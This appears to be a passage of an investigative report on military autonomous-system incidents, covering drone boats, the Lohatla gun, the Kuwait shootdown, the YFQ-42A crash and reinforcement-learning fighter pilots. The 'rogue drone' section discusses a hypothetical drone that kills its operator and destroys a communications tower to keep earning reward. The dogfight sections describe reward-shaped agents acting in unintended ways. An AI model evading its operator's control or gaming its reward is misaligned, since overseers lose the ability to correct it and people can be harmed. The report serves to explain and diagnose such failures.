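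The safety investigation is not public, which is normal for American military safety inquiries. Readers therefore depend on Manson's summary, which does not include the text of the message, the name of the operator's employer or the state of the software when the message arrived.

L3Harris told Manson that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had shown it could control craft from different manufacturers. Both statements may be true, but neither explains why one mistaken message was enough to release a boat under tow. Manson calls the accident a "fat-finger mistake", which attributes it to the operator, much as the Ministry of Defence blamed a Watchkeeper crash on the pilot's decision to cut the engine. The operator's mistake was certainly a causal factor, but so was a design that allowed the message to take effect.

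### An 80-metre rule on a short rope

According to Manson, autonomous mode required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object. She does not explain how the software enforced this, so the following reconstruction is inferred from geometry.

The software is meant to keep the drone boat at least 80 metres from the towboat, which is impossible if the towline is shorter than that. Suppose the line is 15 metres long. At 22 knots, or about 11 metres per second, a free boat could open the distance from 15 to 80 metres in roughly six seconds and then slow down. A boat under tow stops gaining distance once the line is tight, 65 metres short of the minimum, so the software would be expected to keep the power on.

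A towed boat follows behind with its bow normally pointing at the towboat, so driving forwards would at first bring it closer. If the boat gains distance mainly by driving forwards and turning, its route away goes past the towboat. This fits the Navy's statement that it accelerated past the support boat.

Once the line was tight, the boat could move only along an arc around the towboat. Moving along the arc leaves *r* unchanged, so the towboat did not make either side preferable, but docks and other vessels may have. If the software counted both banks as objects, the channel would have had to be at least 160 metres wide to satisfy the rule, even without a towline. In a narrower channel, moving away from one bank brings the boat closer to the other, which could produce the side-to-side swinging and changes of speed that Manson describes.

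A boat can tow a heavy load directly behind it with little danger of rolling over. A strong sideways pull is far more dangerous because a boat is much less stable across its width than along its length. So the rule, which was sensible for open water but was applied to a boat under tow, could explain the capsize without any further fault in the software.

The boat's turn back towards the towboat is harder to explain, since the rule should have sent it the other way. Manson says the reasons remain unclear. The towline may have turned the boat. If the line ran from the bow and the boat was heading away, the pull would have dragged the bow round until it pointed at the towboat, with the engine still driving forwards. Alternatively, the overturned hull may have been too low for the sensors to detect, in which case the software would not have steered the boat away from it. The boat may also have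 been following some other instruction, such as a route.

Investigators could use the logs to tell these explanations apart. If the software was commanding a heading away from the towboat while the boat pointed at it, the rope was probably responsible. If the software commanded the turn, investigators would need to know what it had detected at that moment. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson describes the boat as "coming for the captain". Nothing published suggests that the software was tracking the captain, though it must have looked that way from the water.

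### What the testers changed

The Navy stopped work that day for a safety review and announced additional procedures. Manson reports that the drone boats later gained a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind, and a prominent display of their current mode. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons.

The button is the most useful change because, if it works as she implies, a mistaken message from the dock can no longer release a boat by itself. The mode display helps only if someone is looking at it and has time to act. On 23 June everybody could already see from the boat's movement that something was wrong, but the captain had no way to stop it. A handheld remote is of little use in an emergency unless the towing captain has it. None of the reported fixes gives that captain a stop control or makes the software recognise that the boat is being towed.

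In both harbour accidents, software meant to keep a boat away from others did not suit the parts of a test when another boat had to be close. In Baltimore, the testers had an escort inside the drone boat's detection area and switched off the function that would have reacted to it. At Channel Islands, a similar function apparently came on while the escort was tied to the drone boat. The testers had relied on people to keep the software from acting while the escort was close.

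### The July collision

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and two of its sources verified them.

Reuters identified the boats' makers as two competitors, BlackSea and Saronic, and the name GARC-096 was legible in the footage. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that the stalled boat appears to have been a Corsair, Saronic's model, and the moving one a GARC. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. No official finding appears to have been published since.

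The glitch may explain why one boat stopped, but not why the other failed to go round it. A drifting boat is one of the simplest obstacles to avoid. The video cannot show whether software or a person was steering the moving boat, or whether its collision avoidance was on. Investigators could probably determine both from that boat's logs.

| Possible explanation | What the moving boat's logs would show |
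|---|---|
| Testers had switched off collision avoidance, as in Baltimore | The function disabled before the approach |
| The sensors missed the stalled boat | No track for it |
| The software reacted, but the hull did not | An order to turn or slow, with no response from the steering or engine |
| The software relied on position reports that had stopped | An old or missing position for the stalled boat |
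| A person was steering | Manual commands up to the impact |

Reuters' source claimed there were communication breakdowns, which would fit either a boat that did not respond or a missing position report. However, the claim comes from one unnamed person, and the affected boat is not identified.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The pause is weak evidence about the cause of the collision. L3Harris supplied software for some of the boats in the programme, and Manson reports that its software was on the boat that capsized the towboat in June, but there is no public account of whose software either boat was running in July. The unit may have paused the contract because of the June accident, or for reasons unrelated to either accident.

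Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its August deadline, far fewer than planned. Manson writes that the program's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. Military Times reported that by July 2026 American forces had used three Corsairs to strike a naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran, and that the Navy had held the GARC's first live-fire exercise, against the hulk of an old assault ship off Hawaii.

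## Incidents reported as AI or robot failures before the facts were known

People have sometimes blamed an AI or a robot for an incident before anyone knew whether one was involved. This happened in 2007, after a South African gun killed nine soldiers, and in 2023, after an American colonel described a drone that attacked its operator. It happened again in March and April 2026, when three American fighter jets went down over Kuwait and a prototype drone fighter crashed in California. In the case of the drone boats off California, by contrast, nobody disputes that they carried software that could steer them without a human command.

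### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training centre. The gun was a Swiss design with a computerised sight. The next day, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) reported in *9 killed in army horror* that it had swung through 360 degrees and fired hundreds of shells, and that an officer had tried to shut it down but failed because "the computer gremlin had taken over". In the same article, an army spokesman assumed that the problem was mechanical, although the investigation had barely begun.

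Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air-defence artillery in the 1990s, soon publicly supported the software theory. He told the technology news site ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials. He also said he had heard that Oerlikon warned against making the gun fully automatic, and that South Africa had done so anyway. On 18 October, Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) turned this into a claim that the gun had been operating fully automatically when it killed the soldiers.

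Two days earlier, the defence minister had told parliament the opposite. According to Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, eight guns stood 20 metres apart, facing the same way. The crews had set all of them to manual, which meant aiming at a target and then clamping the barrels. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left towards the other guns and one of its barrels fired 15 to 20 shots.

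Sources disagree on how long the burst lasted. The official text gives less than a second, Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives one-eighth of a second, and Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives two seconds, with eight shells fired. One barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so 15 to 20 shots would take roughly two seconds. On any of these figures, the gun fired far fewer than hundreds of shells and stopped before anyone could have struggled with its controls for long.

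A specialist at the defence publisher Jane's also doubted the software theory, saying it was "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). He suggested that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and spun the turret. The board of inquiry later agreed that the failure was mechanical, but found a different mechanical fault.

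Lekota announced the board's finding on 25 January 2008. According to Semono's *Lekota* (2008), the connection between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun sideways, had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht reported that the police investigation also ruled out software.

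The evidence for a sheared pin is much better than the evidence for the software theory, because inspectors had a broken part and found the same damage on other guns. Failing pins might also explain what Young saw in the 1990s, since the army had commissioned the guns in 1991. But at least nine other guns had sheared pins and apparently hadn't killed anyone, so a broken pin is not a complete explanation.

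It is also unclear what turned the gun. The part's full name, the "hand-motor actuator selector lever", suggests it switched between turning the gun by hand and by motor. If so, a broken pin could have left the lever on manual while the motor was still connected, which would be a mechanical version of a mode error. The board would then have needed to find out what was driving the motor before it could rule out the control system. Alternatively, the recoil from one off-centre barrel might have pushed the gun round without the motor or a computer being involved.

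Young did not accept the board's verdict of "not human negligence" or its silence about other safeguards. He told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to have lacked end-stops, which keep a gun within a set arc and cut its power if it reaches the edge. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, later asked about the gun's static safety pins, which also limit where it can fire. If the end-stops were missing, their absence was a causal factor whatever turned the gun, because a working stop would have kept it from pointing at the next crew.

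Outsiders cannot check this because the full report was still unpublished when Groenewald asked for it. Lekota had promised to make the results public, and a later minister had confirmed that the report was complete.

Schneier on Security's essay *On Robots Killing People*, written at least a decade after the finding, still attributes the deaths to "a possible software failure" in a "robotic" cannon. Within weeks of the accident, MountainRunner's blog post *Automation not a factor in ‘Robotic rampage’?* (2007) had remarked that the presence of automation can change the debate over an incident. The gun had a computer, so a software failure seemed plausible to people who did not know that the crew had set the gun to manual.

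### The rogue drone of 2023

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The drone earned points for finding and destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because those orders kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

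The story spread widely as an account of a real test. On 2 June the Air Force denied running any such simulation, calling the story "a hypothetical thought experiment", as Demarest reported in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton also said that he had misspoken and that nobody had run the experiment. The Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story, but Hamilton was the only source for it and he had withdrawn it.

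He was illustrating a real problem with rewards. A program that learns by trial and error comes to favour whatever earns the most points. OpenAI's boat-racing program, for example, circled in a lagoon because that earned the most points. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites, each worth 10 points, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. The numbers below are invented.

| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Penalty | Total points |
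|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, with no penalty | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Kills the operator, with a 50-point penalty | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, with no penalty | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Kills the operator, when each attack needs approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On short missions, the penalty outweighs the points the drone would gain by killing the operator, but the drone could still stop the orders by attacking the tower. On longer missions, the penalty is too small. With 100 sites and 40 refusals, the drone would gain 400 extra points by killing the operator, far more than it would lose to the penalty.

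The last row of the table is the main weakness in the story. Killing the operator helps the drone only if the software treats the lack of an answer as permission to fire. In Hamilton's account, a human made the final decision on each attack, and if the software needed an explicit "yes" before firing, the drone would have gained nothing by killing the operator. The simulation would also have had to include an operator the drone could hit, and to let the mission continue afterwards. A careful team could avoid these design choices, so such behaviour is possible but has not been shown to be likely.

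Nobody could diagnose the failure because there was no drone, trained policy or log to examine. If a real run had produced the same result, a badly chosen reward would have been only one possible cause. A simulator bug might have awarded points for the wrong target, or the drone might have misclassified the operator's position as a missile site. Investigators would have needed the reward settings and the recorded runs to tell these causes apart. The Air Force had already let trained neural networks fly a modified F-16, which helped make the story believable but was not evidence that this test had taken place.

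### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and it was unclear who had fired. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), used the phrase "Kuwaiti air defenses", which can cover fighters as well as ground-based missile batteries but was easy to read as a reference to Kuwait's Patriots.

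The following day, people familiar with the episode said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired the missiles. An editor at New Lines Magazine knew of the F/A-18 report but still wrote in *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published on 5 March, that the "general consensus" pointed to a Patriot.

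The article offers no evidence that AI was involved. It notes that an F-15 looks quite different from a ballistic missile on military sensors, which is a reason to doubt the Patriot theory, though not a decisive one, because Patriot misclassified aircraft in 2003. But Patriot used written criteria then, so even a repeat of those shootdowns would have been poor evidence about the newer AI systems that worried the editor.

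The evidence that an F/A-18 shot down the F-15s comes mainly from unnamed sources. The Journal had three who knew the inquiry's first findings, according to the Greek news site Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine also had unnamed sources, some of whom may have been the same people. A former fighter pilot took the crews' survival as a sign of a small warhead, and told the magazine that the missile was probably a heat-seeking one fired from behind. These accounts and the damage make an F/A-18 considerably more likely than a Patriot.

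It is still unclear why the Kuwaiti pilot fired. The pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones that were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace, according to Ryan in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. The former pilot explained that a pilot who cannot see another aircraft should query its IFF, then identify it by eye if no friendly reply comes. Nobody has said publicly whether the Kuwaiti pilot did either, or whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. A ground controller or a shared radar picture might also have labelled the jets hostile, in which case software could have contributed.

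The explanation remains unofficial. Central Command declined to discuss the Kuwaiti aircraft during the investigation. In June 2026, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* still described the incident as Kuwaiti friendly fire. Neither government appears to have published its findings since then.

### The YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A uncrewed jet crashed shortly after take-off from its maker's airfield near Palmdale, California. General Atomics built it for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside piloted fighters. Nobody was hurt. The cause was still unknown the next day, according to Lenta.ru's *Ведомый F-35 дрон разбился в США* (2026), which relayed a report by Breaking Defense.

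The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* classed the crash as "a malfunction of the AI system or its integration", citing the drone's reliance on AI for its mission and flight. The monitor marks this explanation as AI-generated, and the label was still there in November 2026.

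By then General Atomics had given a different cause. Its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, published on 21 May 2026, said a safety review had traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company had corrected the software, and flights had resumed.

The autopilot is separate from the software people usually mean by the drone's AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the "AI pilot", which Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing, turns an operator's basic directions into manoeuvres. The autopilot handles the basic flying. It acts autonomously, since nobody commands each movement of the control surfaces, but nothing published suggests that it learned its behaviour from training. The monitor's label is therefore misleading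 unless "AI" includes any software that flies an aircraft.

### How a wrong weight can destroy an aircraft

Lift increases with the square of speed, so an aircraft's stalling speed increases with the square root of its weight. If an aircraft weighs 20 percent more than the weight used by its autopilot, its stalling speed will be about 10 percent higher than that weight implies. Aircraft commonly take off at only 10 to 20 percent above stalling speed, so this error could remove much or all of the safety margin.

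In a stable aircraft, lift acts slightly behind the centre of gravity and tends to push the nose down, and the tail counters this. If the centre of gravity is farther back than the autopilot assumes, the tail counters too strongly and the nose rises, slowing the aircraft. At high altitude it could dive to regain speed, but just after take-off it is too low to do so, and its control surfaces are less effective because it is slow.

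The Aviation Week reporter Steve Trimble interviewed General Atomics' president, David Alexander, at the Berlin air show. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), Trimble described the software as a "non-linear inversion autopilot". Such an autopilot contains equations for how the aircraft moves, and it solves them backwards. An ordinary simulation starts with the position of the tail and calculates how the aircraft will rotate. The autopilot starts with the rotation it wants and calculates where to put the tail. In pitch, with nose-up as positive, the calculation is roughly:

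tail moment needed = (*I* × wanted pitch acceleration) − other moments

A moment is a turning force, and *I* is the aircraft's resistance to changes in rotation. If the equations are accurate, the calculated moments cancel the real ones and the aircraft rotates as commanded. The equations are nonlinear because the forces do not change in proportion to speed or angle. Alexander said that the command limits that protect the aircraft from excessive loads must also change with speed, and that the new autopilot adjusts them automatically.

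The X-15's MH-96 searched for a usable gain in flight, but an inversion autopilot depends on its model, and the weight and centre of gravity are part of that model. If the centre of gravity is a distance *e* behind its assumed position and the lift is *L*, the nose-up acceleration is wrong by:

*L* × *e* / *I*

Suppose the lift is 30,000 newtons, the error is 5 centimetres and *I* is 10,000 kilogram-metres squared. These figures are invented but plausible for a jet of about three tonnes. The resulting error in angular acceleration is 0.15 radians per second squared, or nearly 9 degrees per second squared. Left uncorrected, it would raise the nose by about 4 degrees after one second and 17 degrees after two. A real autopilot also measures the rotation and corrects for it, so it should tolerate small errors, but a large error could need more correction than the tail can supply.

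It is unclear whether this happened to the YFQ-42A. General Atomics' phrase could mean that the software miscalculated the weight and balance, or that it had the right values and used them incorrectly. The company has not said how large the error was or whether the nose went up or down. Some engineers have added neural networks to inversion controllers to correct the controllers' models, but neither the company nor the Air Force has mentioned a neural network on the YFQ-42A.

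### Forty-three flights

Alexander said the new autopilot had "only got like 43 flights", while the company's standard one had flown 9.3 million hours on almost 700,000 sorties. The standard autopilot flies long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard, but the new one has to manage a fighter's tight turns.

So the old autopilot's record is almost no evidence about the new one. Forty-three flights are also too few to reliably find an uncommon fault. A fault that appears on one flight in 50 has about a 42 percent chance of not appearing in 43. This explains how a fault could survive until April, but not why simulation missed it. Engineers can simulate thousands of variations in weight and balance without risking an aircraft, but neither Alexander's remarks nor the company's statement covers what they tested.

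Neither General Atomics nor the Air Force appears to have published the full review. The Air Force took part in it, and technical authorities endorsed the software changes, so the finding has some support beyond the company's word. But Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said only that it had "identified a risk" and learned from the data. The detailed public explanation comes from General Atomics, which was competing with Anduril ahead of a production decision due by the end of September 2026.

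A company in that position would want to present a crash as a small problem that it had fixed. But it would have less reason to invent a fault in its own autopilot when it could have blamed a supplier's part, so the general cause is probably right. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the fix is adequate. At Lohatla, by contrast, the army's explanation served its own interests, since it attributed the failure to a manufacturer that had not reported an earlier one. The manufacturer's local agent did not answer ITWeb's questions. Outsiders cannot compare either explanation with the underlying data.

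### Facts that could have come first

In all four incidents, one or two simple facts would have tested the first explanation, and somebody usually had them within days.

| Incident | Fact that would have tested the early claim | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Lohatla | Whether the gun was on manual, and whether its turning mechanism was intact | The crew and technicians on the day, and the minister four days later |
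| Rogue drone | The name of the simulation, or a single log from it | Hamilton, as soon as a reporter asked |
| Kuwait | Whether an F/A-18 had landed with three missiles missing | Its ground crew that morning |
| YFQ-42A | Which software was flying the aircraft, and what it commanded | General Atomics, from its flight-test data |

Some of these facts narrow down the cause without establishing it. Manual mode at Lohatla made a computer fault much less likely but did not rule one out, and a missing missile would show who fired it but not why the mistake happened. An early report can still be sound if it states only what is known. The OECD monitor could have recorded that an aircraft with AI software had crashed and left the cause blank until someone established which program was in control.

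## Neural-network pilots: AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

As far as is publicly known, the YFQ-42A's autopilot used equations that engineers had written, so they could find the error and correct it. A trained policy replaces those equations with a large set of numbers adjusted during training. In August 2020, one of these policies beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5 to 0 in a simulator. Since December 2022, AI software has also flown the X-62A, a real F-16 that the US Air Force modified for experiments.

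Neither programme has reported an accident. Engineers from the 2020 contest published enough about one policy's training to trace some of its odd behaviour back to that training, but official announcements about the X-62A give much less detail.

### How a network learns to dogfight

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether software could learn close-range air combat. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and coordinated the eight competing teams (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed account of an entry. In it, engineers from Lockheed Martin, the runner-up, describe their design.

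The simulator gave the policy the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. The policy's neural network multiplied these numbers by its weights, combined the results and produced commands for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator then calculated how both aircraft moved over the next fiftieth of a second and returned new observations and a reward. An engagement could last 300 seconds, or 15,000 sets of commands.

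An untrained network flies almost at random. To improve it, the engineers trained a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward would follow from each action. Leaving out a bonus for trying varied actions, the critic learned from this rule:

value of an action = reward now + 0.99 × value of the next situation

After each batch of experience, the training program adjusted the policy's weights to favour actions the critic scored higher. One training run covered tens of thousands of engagements, first against easy scripted opponents and later against earlier versions of the agent. Some policies took up to a month to train.

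The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count for less. At 50 steps a second, a reward 1.4 seconds away counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1 percent as much. A policy could hardly learn a long manoeuvre from the final result alone, so Lockheed's engineers added smaller rewards for being in a good position, a technique called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that it can encourage unintended behaviour.

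### The 2020 match

The final event lasted three days. The teams' agents fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four entered a knockout on the third. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4.

Heron's agent then fought five engagements against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, who used the call sign Banger and flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five, mostly with quick kills as the aircraft first met. Banger survived the early passes only in the last engagement, by manoeuvring hard out of the agent's plane of flight. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a weapons-course graduate by 5 to 0.

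Both agents relied heavily on head-on gun attacks. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which had also entered a team, described such attacks as difficult and "not typically used by fighter pilots" (GTRI). Pilots have good reason to avoid them, since two aircraft flying straight at each other can collide, and each can fire at the other.

### Why head-on attacks paid

The simulator did not model bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was:

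(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

If two aircraft approach each other at 1,600 feet per second (an invented but realistic figure), they cross the damage zone in about 1.6 seconds. An aircraft that holds its aim throughout deals 0.78 units of damage. In that time a policy issues 78 commands, each based on the opponent's exact position, while a human pilot can make only a few corrections. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that giving the policy this "perfect state information" was unrealistic.

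Pope and colleagues list three ways an engagement could end: time ran out, an aircraft lost all its health, or an aircraft flew below 1,000 feet. They do not list collisions, so an agent that flew close to its opponent's nose apparently risked only being shot.

Lockheed's reward formulas made the attack more attractive. Its agent contained three separately trained policies, and a fourth network chose among them ten times a second. One policy, called "control zone", earned rewards for getting behind the opponent. For the two "shooter" policies, the engineers replaced that reward with one that depended only on where the agent's own nose was pointing. The table shows both rewards without the extra points for an aimed shot.

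| Position | Control-zone reward | Shooter reward |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming at the opponent from directly behind | +1 | 0 |
| Nose to nose, both aiming | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent directly behind and aiming | −1 | −1 |

The shooter reward scored head-on attacks and attacks from behind equally. Pope and colleagues say this is why the policies trained with it learned to attack from every side. The policies also lost points when the opponent aimed at them, so a head-on pass earned a net reward only if they aimed better than the opponent.

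Heron may have used different formulas. But every team used the same simulator, which favoured fast, accurate aim at close range, so the explanation probably applies to Heron's agent too. The attacks may not count as unintended behaviour, because DARPA asked for agents that won. The agents did what the scoring rewarded, and the scoring left out some of the reasons pilots fight differently.

### An agent that gave up near-victories

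Lockheed's agent also let opponents escape when they had little health left, which its engineers clearly did not want. In the final, it often stopped attacking inside about 800 feet and manoeuvred for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

The engineers suspected two features of the training. They had given the aircraft ten times their normal health so that agents would get more experience of shooting, but this weakened the incentive to finish a fight quickly. The agent also received no information about how much health its opponent had left.

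Their published formulas suggest another cause, which they do not mention. The table compares the simulator's damage with the rewards they used to train the network that chose among the three policies.

| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Reward for aiming at the opponent | Penalty when the opponent aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| 1,200 | 0.72 | 4.9 | −5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 2.5 | −5.0 |
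| 800 | 0.88 | 0.1 | −5.0 |

A shot did more damage at closer range, but below about 1,000 feet the reward for aiming almost disappeared, while the penalty for being in the opponent's sights remained. At 800 feet, continuing the attack could add almost nothing to the network's reward and could reduce it a great deal. The agent's behaviour closely matched these incentives. The aiming reward in the three policies' own formulas faded in the same way.

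All of these causes may have contributed. The engineers could have separated their effects by retraining the agent with normal health, then with the opponent's health added to its observations, and then with a reward that stayed high at close range. They report no such test.

### Into a real aircraft

In December 2022, four organisations loaded their software into the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA had planned to fly small drones first but skipped that stage. The X-62A fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons.

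Shield AI, one of the four, says in *Autonomy for the World* that it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate", so some of its software in these flights may have followed written rules rather than a trained network. After an accident, investigators would first have to find out which kind of software had chosen the action.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which DARPA did not specify. A real aircraft can differ from its simulation in many ways, such as how quickly its control surfaces respond. Delays of that kind contributed to the X-15's oscillations, and a policy trained only on a simulated aircraft that responded faster could cause similar oscillations.

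A safety pilot was on board to take control if necessary. According to Edwards Air Force Base, test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights there. This is good evidence that the software did nothing the pilots considered dangerous, but only weak evidence that it always behaved as intended. A pilot would have no reason to switch off an agent for giving up near-victories, as Lockheed's did in 2020.

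The software also changed quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers could switch between sets of algorithms on board in minutes. For each flight test, Johns Hopkins APL coordinated changes from several teams to the agents, control laws, network limits and onboard software. Two flights on the same day might have used different policies, so an accident investigator would need a record of which version of every component was in use at the time.

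### Missile evasion and live intercepts

In 2025, Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School trained software to evade missiles in a project called Have Remy. During flights late that year, the aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and the software manoeuvred the aircraft without the pilot's control, Defense One (2026) reported. First Lieutenant James Wang, who rode in the front seat on one flight, told Aerospace America it was "extremely nauseating". His reaction is weak evidence about the software, because evading a missile takes violent manoeuvres whoever is flying.

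Lockheed said it had trained the software on billions of simulated missions and flown more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The students also gave feedback on monitoring algorithms that measured how closely the software's behaviour in flight matched its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor cannot detect unwanted behaviour that the policy learned in simulation and repeated in flight, because it only detects differences between the two.

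Lockheed says in *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* that its engineers recreated in simulation the behaviour they had seen in flight, and developed and tested updates within hours. A learned system needs this kind of diagnosis and correction, but the company does not describe any behaviour that it recreated or corrected, so outsiders cannot judge whether the engineers found the causes or just adjusted the training until the behaviour went away.

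Until 2026, the X-62A's software had not worked with a real sensor. An Air Force test pilot listed this among the aircraft's limitations in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), along with the lack of uncooperative opponents. The Test Pilot School then ran a project called HAVE HEAT, which ended in April 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. In eight flights, the software intercepted a live T-38 jet 27 times, using an infrared sensor in a pod under the X-62A. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) called the intercepts successful but did not say how many the software had attempted, or whether the T-38 tried to escape. The Air Force plans to give the X-62A a radar next.

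Real sensors make diagnosis harder because a false reading can also cause a bad manoeuvre. When the simulator supplied exact positions, the cause had to be the policy or the software around it.

### Replaying a network's decision

No X-62A accident has been investigated, but an investigation would start by running the recorded inputs through the exact version of the network that flew, to check that it produced the recorded commands. If it did not, either the record would be incomplete or something outside the network would have changed the commands.

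The record has to include observations from more than one moment. Lockheed's 2020 agent, for example, also used the change in many measurements over the previous ten steps, or a fifth of a second. The agent chose among three policies, and a log of those choices would show whether it had picked an unsuitable policy or picked a suitable one that flew badly. For policies that pick their actions partly at random, the log must also include the random numbers.

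The type of graphics processor can change the outcome of a simulated dogfight. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on identical inputs and found that outputs differed by about a millionth between processor types. They suspected differences in rounding. These errors built up 50 times a second, so the simulated aircraft followed different paths and some wins became losses. The engineers reduced the problem by truncating the observations to six decimal places and the commands to two. Investigators can largely avoid the problem by checking each recorded step separately, so that errors don't build up.

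Matching the commands is only the first step. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Pentagon, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue that investigators must also find out whether the machine misperceived its surroundings, perceived them correctly but reasoned badly, or understood the situation and chose badly. This requires logs of the machine's internal states. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems have no clear boundaries between these stages. A network that turns observations directly into stick movements may contain no separate picture of the world for an investigator to examine.

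### A three-input example

A counterfactual test can show which observation made the difference. The following policy and all its numbers are invented. The policy decides whether to continue an attack, using its aim error *e* in degrees, the distance *d* in thousands of feet and the closing speed *v* in hundreds of feet per second. It calculates

score = min(*v*, 4) − *e* − *d*

where min(*v*, 4) means the smaller of *v* and 4. It continues the attack if the score is above zero and breaks off if it is not.

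If the aircraft kept flying head-on at an opponent when its designers wanted it to break off, investigators would replay the decision, then change one input at a time.

| Replay | *e* | *d* | *v* | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1 | 1.2 | 16 | 1.8 | Continue |
| Larger aim error | 2 | 1.2 | 16 | 0.8 | Continue |
| Greater distance | 1 | 2.5 | 16 | 0.5 | Continue |
| Lower closing speed | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | −1.2 | Break off |

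Of these three changes, only the lower closing speed makes the policy break off. This result depends on which changes the investigators chose to test, since an aim error of 3 degrees would also have made it break off. They need to justify each alternative value and avoid combinations that could not occur in flight, because a network's response to an impossible situation is weak evidence of how it behaves in the real one.

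The test shows that the high closing speed kept the attack going, but not why training produced a policy that continues an attack when closing speed is high. Perhaps fast passes usually succeeded in training because the simulated opponents aimed badly, or perhaps the simulator did not penalise collisions. The engineers may also have rewarded closing quickly from behind, as Lockheed's did for one of its policies, and the behaviour carried over to head-on attacks. Each of these training histories could produce the same formula, and therefore the same replay.

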